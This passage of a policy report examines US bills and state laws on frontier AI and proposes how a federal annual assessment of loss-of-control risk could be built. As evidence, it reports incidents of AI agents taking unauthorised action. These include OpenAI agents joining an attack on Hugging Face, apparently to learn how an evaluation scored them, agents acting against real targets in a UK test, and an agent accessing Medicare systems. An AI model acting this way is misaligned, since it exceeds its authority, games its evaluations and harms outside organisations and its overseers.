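People who doubt the danger object instead that, read literally, the bill would require the Secretary to propose regulation even if the tests found little to worry about. The plan must recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and the program must develop options that include "potential nationalization" in case superintelligence seems likely. Requiring proposals whatever the tests find is hard to reconcile with the sponsors' stated purpose of basing regulatory decisions on empirical testing. Congress could fix this by letting the Secretary recommend no new rules.

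### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would collect far more information than Hawley and Blumenthal's bill but require a much narrower government report. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December, possibly as part of a larger package.

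The bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It groups developers into tiers by size, and each tier adds duties to those of the one before it.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
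| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Publish a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit; summarise the risks of internal use every three months |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years | Retain a government-licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them, which could become a problem as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then after two years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations by using about 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the law would not cover the new model.

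The incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get around controls. The Hugging Face attack would probably have counted as a loss of control, although the bill does not define that term. The 72 hours start only when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened.

The verifiers would have the best access. They could see a company's unredacted records, inspect its systems and question its staff about internal use as well as released products. They would send each report to the Under Secretary and the company simultaneously. Their task is to decide whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's anticipated benefits outweigh that risk, given the probability and size of both. In its simplest form, the test is

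expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × loss

Suppose that a model's expected benefits are $1 trillion, and that extinction is counted as the loss of eight billion lives at $10 million each, or $80 quadrillion. The model would pass only if its chance of causing extinction were below one in 80,000. Nobody can measure a probability that small for AI. The bill counts only "foreseeable and material" risks, so a verifier could avoid the problem by deciding that extinction is not one. The Under Secretary's rules would have to settle whether verifiers must give an estimate that nobody can defend or may ignore extinction.

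The federal report is much less ambitious. From 1 January 2028, the Under Secretary would send Congress and the President an annual report containing only anonymised totals of safety incidents. By then the department should also have the companies' quarterly summaries and might have the first verifiers' reports, but the bill doesn't require anyone to combine this information into a judgement about the danger.

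The Secretary of Commerce would make such a judgement only in an emergency. After finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and orders could be renewed. Congress would receive each order within three days, along with any technical assessment behind it. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier.

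Trahan is rewriting the bill. Lau and colleagues describe a version that would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. An assessor could then learn what share of research AI does, which is one of the most important facts that companies now keep private. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan has published only a summary.

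### Other proposals in Congress

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, rests on the conclusion that superintelligence is too dangerous to build. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules. The agency would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". When the bill was introduced in September 2026, the Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

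The sponsors' outline would require the agency to decide which systems count as superintelligent, but not to estimate existential risk. One part of the definition covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Two competent examiners could disagree about whether some present models already meet that definition, and the answer would determine whether a company had committed a crime.

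Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. In Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Senate aide and a lobbyist describe a plan that would let the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test companies' products. Federal courts might also have a role if the government wanted to block a release. Cruz told reporters in November that he hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

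The negotiators had not publicly defined "reasonable". American courts sometimes apply a test from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Under that test, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the loss. A duty of care judged this way would also depend on an estimate of the probability, but a judge might have to make that estimate after the harm had occurred.

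Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several narrower proposals. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would require prompt reports of loss of control, dangerous hacking ability and unsafe self-improvement. Representative Deborah Ross's proposal would make it easier to report AI flaws voluntarily. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. All three would help an assessor or an emergency planner, but none would create a duty to assess existential risk.

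Congress has already ordered one relevant study. The annual defence authorization act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to study the likely course of advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work). The committee's report is due at the end of January 2027, but it may say little about extinction because the committee's main concern is military use and foreign competition. In November, lawmakers were trying to use the 2027 act to limit sales of AI chips to China, which would not produce an assessment.

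### What the states already collect

California has the most developed reporting system. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. From January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised totals. The FRONTIER Act copies much of this system.

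The quarterly summaries cover the stage of development that federal officials find hardest to see. But companies write the summaries themselves, and the office has no general power to inspect the records behind them. California may pass incident reports to the federal government, so a federal assessor could ask for them without waiting for Congress.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Under the New York State Senate's text, an office within the Department of Financial Services is in charge, and large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. Illinois's SB 315 is similar, but it is the only one of the three laws that requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

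### The measures side by side

| Measure and status | Who reports to whom | Risk | How often | Access | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938, pending | Energy Secretary to Congress | Existential risk, loss of control, weapons, the economy, civil liberties | Within 360 days, then yearly | Code, data, weights and other material on request | No duty to publish |
| FRONTIER Act, pending and under revision | Developers and verifiers to Commerce; Commerce to Congress and the President | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | 72 hours for incidents; every three months; every six months; yearly from 2028 | Verifiers see unredacted records | Redacted audits and verifiers' reports |
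| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, pending | New agency monitors developers | Superintelligence and other dangerous capabilities | Continuous monitoring | At all stages of development | No rule in the sponsors' outline |
| Senate talks, no agreed bill | Developers to Commerce | Harm that reasonable precautions could prevent | On request | Government auditors test products | Unsettled |
| Defence act for 2026, enacted | Pentagon to Congress | Advanced AI, from a military viewpoint | Once, in January 2027 | No new power over developers | Goes to defence committees |
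| State laws: California in force, New York from January 2027, Illinois | Developers to state offices; California's office to legislature and governor | Catastrophes, defined in California as in the FRONTIER Act with small differences | 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) for incidents; quarterly summaries and yearly totals in California | Company accounts; third-party audits in Illinois | Safety frameworks; anonymised totals in California |

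Only S. 2938 requires a federal official to evaluate existential risk from AI. The FRONTIER Act also requires judgements, but about whether a particular company's precautions are adequate or a particular model is an immediate danger. California's system and the FRONTIER Act's yearly report mainly gather data.

A legislator could learn little from that data alone. If anonymised totals show 40 incidents in a year, all of them may have happened at one careless company, or they may be spread across ten companies with similar problems. The totals also don't show how much AI agents were used. If incidents doubled while use tripled, the rate per task would have fallen by a third, but a report that counted only incidents would make it look as if the rate had risen. Better monitoring could also raise the count even if models behaved the same way.

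The two main bills would work better together than separately. Obernolte and Trahan's bill provides a regular supply of incident reports but doesn't require anyone to judge the overall danger from them. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill assigns someone to make that judgement, but they would have no regular supply of reports to base it on.

### The dispute over state laws

The most contentious question is whether federal law should override state law, which is called preemption. Lawmakers had still not agreed on it in December, according to the Associated Press. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning independent audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still enforce general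 laws, protect minors and regulate how businesses use AI.

An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would have overridden state laws on how developers build models, for a period of three years. When asked about the frontier safety laws, Trahan's office (2026) replied that the federal government could implement their protections better, while state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce them. The case for federal implementation is persuasive for a national assessment of risk, because a catastrophe would cross state borders and one federal office with every company's reports could compare them more easily than three state offices could.

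Industry groups also want one set of rules, and they emphasise cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions, and it is weak evidence about the FRONTIER Act because it concerns state AI laws in general. In the same analysis, the group counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but only a few such laws deal with catastrophic risk.

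Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, accepts that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he opposes a broad freeze on state laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a panel described by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. His own bill would have required frontier developers in Utah to report safety incidents within 15 days. It failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The administration opposed a state reporting rule when no federal one existed, which weakens the argument that states should wait for the federal government.

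In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Republicans then considered adding a ban to the defence act for 2026 but gave up, as Fox News' *State-level AI rules survive — for now — as Senate sinks moratorium* reported. In December 2025, President Trump responded with an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a President has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

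Trahan's rewrite offers a compromise called floor preemption. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could keep rules that protect people better. Someone would still have to decide which rules those are, including, for example, whether a state law with a shorter reporting deadline but weaker audits qualifies.

The greatest danger for an assessor is that fewer reports would reach any government than today, which could happen if Congress ended the state systems and the Commerce Department enforced the new law weakly. The introduced bill reduces this danger by letting state attorneys general receive the reports and sue companies that break the rules. A federal floor that left state laws in place would reduce it further, because California could keep collecting its own summaries.

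### Cost, competition and choice of agency

S. 2938 would require the Energy Department to test every frontier model in secure facilities, but it provides no money for the work. The June draft was more realistic. It would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the Commerce Department's testing centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is ten times the centre's present allocation. An authorisation only permits Congress to spend the money, so the centre would still depend on a separate vote each year.

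Audits would also bring companies risk and expense. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, an industry group, objected that the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors have partly met this concern by letting developers impose security rules on auditors and redact secrets from published reports. The direct cost looks bearable, since a verifier that charged $50 million a year would take about 1.5% of what the smallest company in the top tier spends on AI.

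Critics of regulation argue that such rules help China. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, claimed that SB 53 would drive investment and jobs to places with lighter rules, according to Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards*. Anthropic endorsed the same bill, arguing that developers could compete while being open about dangerous capabilities. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, replies in a statement from Obernolte's office that it applies to a "handful of companies" and spares start-ups. That addresses the worry about small firms but not the one about China, since those companies are the ones competing at the frontier. The better reply is that the incident reports and summaries would not delay a release. The argument about China has much more force against an emergency order or a long pause,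 which would cause a delay.

The bills also differ on who should be in charge. The Department of Energy has little experience regulating software companies. The Commerce Department houses the testing centre but also promotes American business, and the FRONTIER Act would let its Secretary appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote. Choosing Commerce has become harder to defend since House Democrats began investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on chip exports. A new department would not inherit these problems but would take longer to create.

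Any of these bills also needs the President's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In September, Trump suggested that he would not sign new AI rules because existing powers were adequate. An override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats will have at least 259 and 56, so they would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. A short reporting duty would be easier to enact inside a defence bill that the President wants to sign, and Congress passed the 2022 Act as part of a defence bill.

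## What could an annual federal report contain?

A reporting duty has to specify what officials report, even if it is short enough to fit inside a defence bill. The 2022 Act listed nine matters, but the assessment that followed omitted several of them, and no one had to explain why. An annual report on AI needs a list that separates evidence from opinion, so that a senator who rejects the conclusions can still use the data.

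### Twelve parts

| Part | What goes into it |
|---|---|
| Scope and definitions | Separate entries for extinction, global catastrophe and permanent loss of control, over one year and 30 years |
| Measured capabilities | Test results for hacking, biology, chemistry, self-replication and long tasks, with the number of attempts |
| Model behaviour | How often models disobey, deceive, or act differently when they recognise a test |
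| Safeguards | How long an expert needs to defeat them, and what share of misbehaviour the developer's monitoring catches |
| Incidents and near misses | Cause, severity, days until discovery, days until disclosure, and how much people used the system |
| Automation of AI research | The share of working time that AI has taken over, and the effect on the speed of research |
| Scenarios | Step-by-step accounts of possible accidents and attacks, from costly ones to fatal ones |
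| Likelihood and confidence | A probability range for each outcome, and a separate statement of how good the evidence is |
| Dissent | Signed disagreements, with reasons |
| Changes since last year | Which judgements moved, and whether new evidence or new reasoning moved them |
| Limits of the evidence | What the assessors asked for and did not get |
| Recommendations | Options with their costs, including the option of no new rules |

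The *China AI Power Report Act*, a 2026 U.S. Senate bill by Jon Husted and Mark Warner, shows how much detail Congress can demand. It would require a report on Chinese AI within 180 days and then yearly for three years. Officials would have to cover details such as the transistor counts of Chinese chips and the unit cost of humanoid robots. They would also have to evaluate whether leading Chinese models can hack, understand virology or substantially automate AI research, and compare them with American models. If Congress passed only this bill, it would receive regular reports on dangerous abilities in Chinese models, but less complete information about American ones.

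Two features of the bill are worth copying. It requires trends over at least five years for several industries, and it lets officials add any measure for chips that becomes relevant later. Trends are harder to maintain for AI because models soon solve the hardest tasks in a test. Statisticians who track consumer prices face a similar problem when a product disappears from the shops, and one solution is to price both the old product and its replacement for a while. Assessors could run an old test alongside the new one for a year. The bill's length is less worth copying, because an agency can fill in dozens of headings without reaching a view on the danger.

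The part of the report on safeguards needs a common scale, because a table that copied each company's own rating would mislead readers. Developers' published danger thresholds differ substantially, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

Assessors could draw on Jackson's RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), for the report's scenarios. Jackson argues that much strategic thinking about AI has concentrated on two extremes, abundance and extinction, and outlines four futures between them. In each, AI brings large benefits, but accidents of different kinds and sizes offset some of them. These middle cases belong in a report on existential risk because a series of smaller accidents could weaken the institutions that would have to stop a larger one. Readers who regard AI as a normal technology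 could also compare these cases with their own expectations.

Recorded dissent is useful only if the dissenters say what evidence would change their minds. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* recommends asking this of anyone who proposes an AI policy, along with whether they expect the evidence to arrive before the chance to act has passed. The annual report should include each dissenter's answers to both questions. An assessor who fears a sudden takeover might answer that decisive evidence would come too late, and Congress would then know that waiting for better tests could not resolve that disagreement.

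For the last part, Congress should request options and their likely effects rather than recommendations for legislation. Presidents of both parties have treated statutory orders to recommend legislation as optional, because the Constitution leaves it to the President to judge which measures to recommend. A request for options avoids that argument.

### Likelihood and confidence

American intelligence analysts already have a standard vocabulary for describing how likely an event is. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, sets it out in a directive, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts who express a likelihood must use terms from one of two equivalent sets.

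| Term | Equivalent | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence, unlike likelihood, describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are, and analysts usually call it high, moderate or low. An analyst can be highly confident that an ordinary coin has a roughly even chance of landing heads. If a stranger has bent the coin, the best estimate may still be roughly even, but confidence is low because a few tosses could change that estimate. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since a reader could take "low confidence that an attack is likely"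 to mean that an attack is unlikely.

This system lets an assessor take a position without inventing a precise figure. An assessor who writes "very unlikely" commits to a range of 5% to 20%, which excludes both the zero implied by a President and the 50% given by a researcher. The UK AI Security Institute's directors used the word "could" in their letter to the Prime Minister, which is compatible with either estimate.

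The confidence levels need better definitions than intelligence agencies have given them. According to a brief from the National Intelligence University, the 2007 version of the directive required analysts to state their confidence but did not define the levels, so agencies used them inconsistently. An AI report could define low confidence to mean that one plausible new finding would move the judgement by two bands or more.

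The bottom of the scale is the bigger problem for existential risk. The lowest band starts at 1%, so the scale cannot distinguish a chance of one in 200 from one in a million. The scale also labels a 4% chance of human extinction "almost no chance", although it corresponds to an expected loss of 320 million lives. An AI report should print the numbers beside the words and add lower bands, such as 0.1% to 1% and 0.01% to 0.1%. Each of these spans a factor of ten, so an assessor only has to estimate the order of magnitude. An assessor who cannot do that can give a range that covers several bands.

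An experienced intelligence writer argues the opposite in The Cipher Brief, that the bands are already too fine for predicting human behaviour. The writer, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, says that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework. This low use is a reason for Congress to require the percentages by law instead of relying on future authors to include them voluntarily.

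Assessors could also build a record that others can check. Suppose each edition contained 20 or more forecasts that come true or fail within a year, such as whether a model will complete a particular simulated attack. If assessors called 20 of those events "unlikely", between four and nine of them should happen. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average of

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A good score would not validate an estimate of extinction. It would show whether the assessors understand where the technology is going in the short run, and whether they are habitually alarmist or complacent.

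### A worked entry on loss of control

The entry below uses evidence that was public at the start of December 2026. Measured statements report a count or a test result. Inferred statements go beyond those results by using arithmetic or an assumption. The entry states any such assumption, as the intelligence directive also requires.

| Basis | Statement |
|---|---|
| Measured | In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face. |
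| Measured | The UK AI Security Institute ran one cyber test 122 times with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real targets. |
| Measured | Australia's government learned of an OpenAI agent's access to Medicare systems 84 days after it happened. |
| Measured | In self-replication tests published in 2025, models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to stay installed on new machines. |
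| Inferred | In the conditions of the British cyber test, the true rate of unauthorised action probably lies between 4.5% and 14%. This assumes that the runs were independent. |
| Inferred | The agents that attacked Hugging Face mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation scored them. This assumes that their written reasoning reflects what drove them. |
| Inferred | Models have become better at self-replication since those tests. This assumes that progress on other cyber tasks carries over. |

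Every line of the next table is a judgement that no agency has made. The figures only illustrate what an agency could defend.

| Outcome | Likelihood | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| In 2027, an American developer's AI agents again take unauthorised action against an outside organisation | Almost certain (95–99%) | High |
| In 2027, an AI system runs for 30 days on computers that its developer cannot shut down | Very unlikely (5–20%) | Low |
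| In 2027, loss of control causes human extinction | Below 0.1% | Moderate |
| Within 30 years, loss of control causes human extinction | 0.1% to 20% | Low |

The first likelihood rests on simple arithmetic. At least four separate episodes became public in 2026: the Medicare breach, the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's disclosure about three organisations, and the British test. If such episodes occur independently at a rate of four a year, the chance of at least one in a year is

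1 − e⁻⁴ ≈ 98%

Better monitoring could stop some of them, but companies are also running more agents. The 30-day outcome has much weaker support because no public case of it exists and the relevant tests are more than a year old.

Confidence is higher in the estimate for extinction in 2027 than in the 30-year estimate because the evidence for 2027 concerns present systems. Even Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, who fear extinction later, regard the danger from current models as very small. The upper end of the 30-year range is high enough to allow for Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 2% chance that a tenth of humanity would die, assuming slow progress. The lower end of the range is below 2% because killing everyone is much harder.

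Even a range as wide as 0.1% to 20% for the risk of extinction can inform a vote. A $10 billion program that cut that risk by a tenth would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test at any point in the range. The same range cannot settle whether to halt frontier development for years, and the entry should state this limit.

The entry should end by listing the findings that would change it. If, in a realistic test, a model copied itself to a new machine and stayed there undetected, the likelihood of the 30-day outcome should rise by at least one band. The likelihood would fall if logs of millions of internal tasks contained no serious misbehaviour and an outsider had checked how much misbehaviour the company's monitoring catches.

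### The National Climate Assessment

The Global Change Research Act of 1990 requires a scientific assessment of climate change at least every four years. Hundreds of scientists, most of them unpaid, write it for an interagency program. The National Academies review the drafts, the public can comment, and the authors reply to the comments in writing. The assessment also gives likelihood and confidence separately, so this method works outside intelligence analysis.

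Review protected the content of the National Climate Assessment well. In November 2018, the first Trump administration released an edition that forecast large economic losses from warming. The President told reporters he didn't believe it, but his officials had not rewritten the findings.

The deadlines and the authors had less protection. The government missed the 2004 deadline, environmental groups sued, and in 2007 a federal court found that it had broken the law. The overdue assessment came out in 2009. In April 2025, the second Trump administration dismissed the nearly 400 contributors working on the sixth edition, after ending the contract that supplied much of the program's staff. By July, the website that held the earlier editions was offline. The 1990 Act was not repealed, but it does little to stop an administration from dismissing authors and choosing others it prefers.

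### The Annual Threat Assessment

The intelligence agencies gave no public threat briefing in 2020, after President Trump had rebuked their leaders over their testimony the year before. At the end of that year, Congress required a threat assessment every year by law. Tulsi Gabbard (2026), then Director of National Intelligence, cited that requirement when she presented the 2026 edition to senators in person. Officials can hardly hide a report that they have to defend at a televised hearing.

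The agencies also released ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) on 18 March, four days after the cutoff for the information it uses. By contrast, RAND's team searched the literature for its assessment 13 months before publication.

AI has a larger role in ODNI's 2026 Annual Threat Assessment than in the previous two editions, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Most of the short section on AI concerns competition with China, chips and military use. On loss of control, ODNI writes that "it is essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines", but it gives no likelihood or time period and doesn't explain how people might lose control. ODNI is willing to use numbers when it has a method. In the same document, it forecasts that the number of missiles threatening the United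 States will grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. The assessment's focus on threats "primarily during the next year" also leaves little room for loss of control, which most people who believe in the danger expect later.

A review in The National Interest (2026) praises the edition's analysis of cyber threats but says it hedges on the most pressing ones. Other gaps look political. Defense One found no meaningful mention of election interference or disinformation. Officials had discussed both at length in 2024, before the new administration dismantled government work on the subject. The foreword credits success at the border to "President Trump sealing the U.S.–Mexico border", although the intelligence directive forbids analysts to shape their work to support a policy viewpoint. In May 2025, Gabbard dismissed the acting head of the National Intelligence Council, which prepares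 the assessment, weeks after the council contradicted the administration about Venezuela. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. Whatever her reasons, the dismissal could discourage analysts from contradicting the President on AI.

### The Financial Stability Oversight Council

Some observers blamed the 2008 financial crisis on regulators who each watched only one part of the financial system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025). Congress created the council in 2010 so that regulators would consider the system as a whole. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and other financial regulators vote. Oversight of AI is similarly fragmented, so the council is a closer precedent than the climate assessment.

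With the Financial Stability Oversight Council's annual report, each voting member must sign a statement to Congress that the government and the financial industry are taking all reasonable steps to keep the system stable. A member who doesn't believe this must instead sign a statement of what else they should do. The chair then testifies in both chambers, according to the statute's text on GovInfo. According to FindLaw's copy, the council can also request data from a dedicated research office. That office can subpoena financial companies. An AI panel with the same signing rule could not use vague wording to hide disagreement among its members, although those who depend on the President for their jobs may still prefer to sign the first statement.

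FSOC (2025) kept the annual report's legal form but changed its purpose. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told senators that earlier editions had described nearly every major market as a vulnerability (*Statement from Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent*). The 2025 edition is organised around economic growth and security, and the responsible use of AI is one of its four priorities. Bloomberg Law's *Bessent Emphasizes Economic Growth in Bid to Ease Regulation* (2025) linked its release to his campaign to reduce financial rules.

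Bessent's criticism of the old format is reasonable, because a report that lists everything as a danger doesn't help readers choose among them. But his approach lets the chair decide each year which dangers count, and in the same testimony he dismissed climate-related financial risk as a distraction. Congress could prevent this in an AI report by setting a fixed list of core questions and requiring a written reason for dropping any subject an earlier edition covered.

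Congress also gets a second opinion on finance. After a quarterly update on 29 September 2026, the council concluded that the financial system "remains resilient and poised to support economic growth" (*Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring*, 2026). Six weeks later the Federal Reserve, which has more independence from the White House, published its own half-yearly report. It identified the web of financing behind data centres as a source of vulnerabilities that need close monitoring. The two findings are compatible, but the council's conclusion alone would have given Congress less reason for concern.

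### Is once a year often enough?

If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, close to the rate that the UK AI Security Institute calculated from METR's software tests, it grows eightfold between annual reports. If assessors take six months to write and clear the report, its evidence will be 18 months old when the next edition arrives, and the length of task will have grown about 23-fold. With a delay of only four days, like that between the threat assessment's cut-off date and its release, the growth would be little more than eightfold. An eightfold increase is enough to make last year's list of what models cannot do unreliable, though it does not make AI eight times as dangerous.

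Opinion can change just as fast. The share of market contacts who named AI as a risk to financial stability rose from 50% in the Federal Reserve's spring survey to 87% in its autumn survey, according to CNA's *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (2026). The autumn figure represents only 20 of 23 people, according to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026). Even so, if half of a large population still held that view, a random sample of 23 would include 20 or more such people only about once in 4,000 draws. An annual spring survey would not have detected the change until 2027.

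A full report every year would work better than one every three months, which would leave the assessors little time for new tests. A short quarterly update, like the council's monitor, would cover the measured parts, and an extra notice would follow any important event. Mengesha and colleagues recommend reviewing plans whenever conditions reach signposts that officials have agreed on in advance. The Federation of American Scientists proposes tracking a small set of indicators, including how long AI systems can work alone and how much AI research they do, and tying those indicators to decisions. The following triggers would fit a report on existential risk.

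| Trigger | Deadline for notice to Congress |
|---|---|
| AI agents act against an outside organisation without authorisation | 7 days after officials learn of it |
| A developer fails to shut down one of its own systems | 24 hours after officials learn of it |
| The length of task that models can complete has quadrupled since the last full report | 30 days |
| A model solves every task in the hardest test set | 30 days |
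| AI does more than half of a leading developer's research, measured in working time | 30 days |

If task length doubles every four months, it would quadruple about eight months after each full report, so that trigger would produce roughly one notice a year. Some notices would be unimportant. If each of the five triggers had a 20% chance of a false alarm in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be about 67%. Congress can tolerate that if a trigger requires only a notice and a new review of the affected entries. Using the same triggers to halt a company's work automatically would be much riskier, because those with money at stake would then dispute whether a threshold had been crossed. Mengesha and colleagues warn that such disputes have blocked joint action in climate negotiations.

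### What the statute must supply

| Provision | What it should require | A failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Named author | One official who signs the report, and outside scientists whom that official cannot dismiss for their findings | The dismissal of the climate assessment's authors |
| Fixed questions | A core list that stays the same, with reasons for any omission | The missing items in the 2024 assessment |
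| Funding | Money for several years, set aside for testing and writing | The climate program's lost contract |
| Access | Power to obtain logs, test results and unreleased models | The 2022 Act, which has no such power |
| Review | Outside review, with a written reply to every comment | The AI chapter of 2024, which rested its 30-year judgement on papers about other subjects |
| Deadline | A fixed date, and a substitute author if the official misses it | The five-year delay to the second climate assessment |
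| Duty to respond | A written answer to each finding, followed by a hearing | The 2024 assessment, which no Secretary had to defend |

The oversight council's budget gives a rough idea of what it would cost to combine the evidence. It is $9.3 million for the 2027 fiscal year, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring*. But the council relies on regulators who already employ many analysts and collect their own data. An AI panel would need at least another $9.3 million for testing.

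A reporting deadline is easy to ignore if missing it has no consequence. Since 1986, the law has required the President to send Congress a national security strategy every year. George W. Bush and Barack Obama each sent two in eight years, and Joe Biden sent one in four. Congress has sometimes withheld part of the Pentagon's travel budget until overdue reports arrived. For a late AI report, it could instead direct GAO, its own auditor, to publish whatever evidence the agencies had collected by the deadline, so that an official could not suppress the subject by missing the date.

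Even timely reports often change nothing. Two past reports gave sound warnings but did not oblige anyone to act. In early 2001, a commission led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned of attacks on American soil and proposed a homeland security agency. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, after the September 11 attacks. In their 2019 threat assessment, the intelligence agencies warned that the country remained vulnerable to a large outbreak of contagious disease, a year before COVID-19 reached it.

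Reports have more effect when someone must answer them. GAO follows up its own recommendations, and by its count agencies carry out roughly three-quarters of them within four years. Most of these recommendations are for modest administrative changes, so the rate would be much lower for a proposal to restrict a major industry. Transport safety is a closer precedent. When the National Transportation Safety Board investigates a crash and makes recommendations to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and can refuse, but must explain why.

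An AI law could set the same 90-day period. The President could still reject a finding that the danger is growing, but an official would have to sign the rejection and defend it before a committee. A similar requirement for pandemics would not have made the 2019 warning more persuasive, but it would have forced someone to tell Congress, months before the pandemic, whether the country was ready and, if not, why.

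## Should the assessments be public?

An official can defend a finding to a committee in a closed room without anyone outside the room learning what it was. A reporting law must therefore specify who may read the assessment. The Trump administration made two such decisions about AI testing in the summer of 2026 and chose secrecy both times.

### The halt in publication

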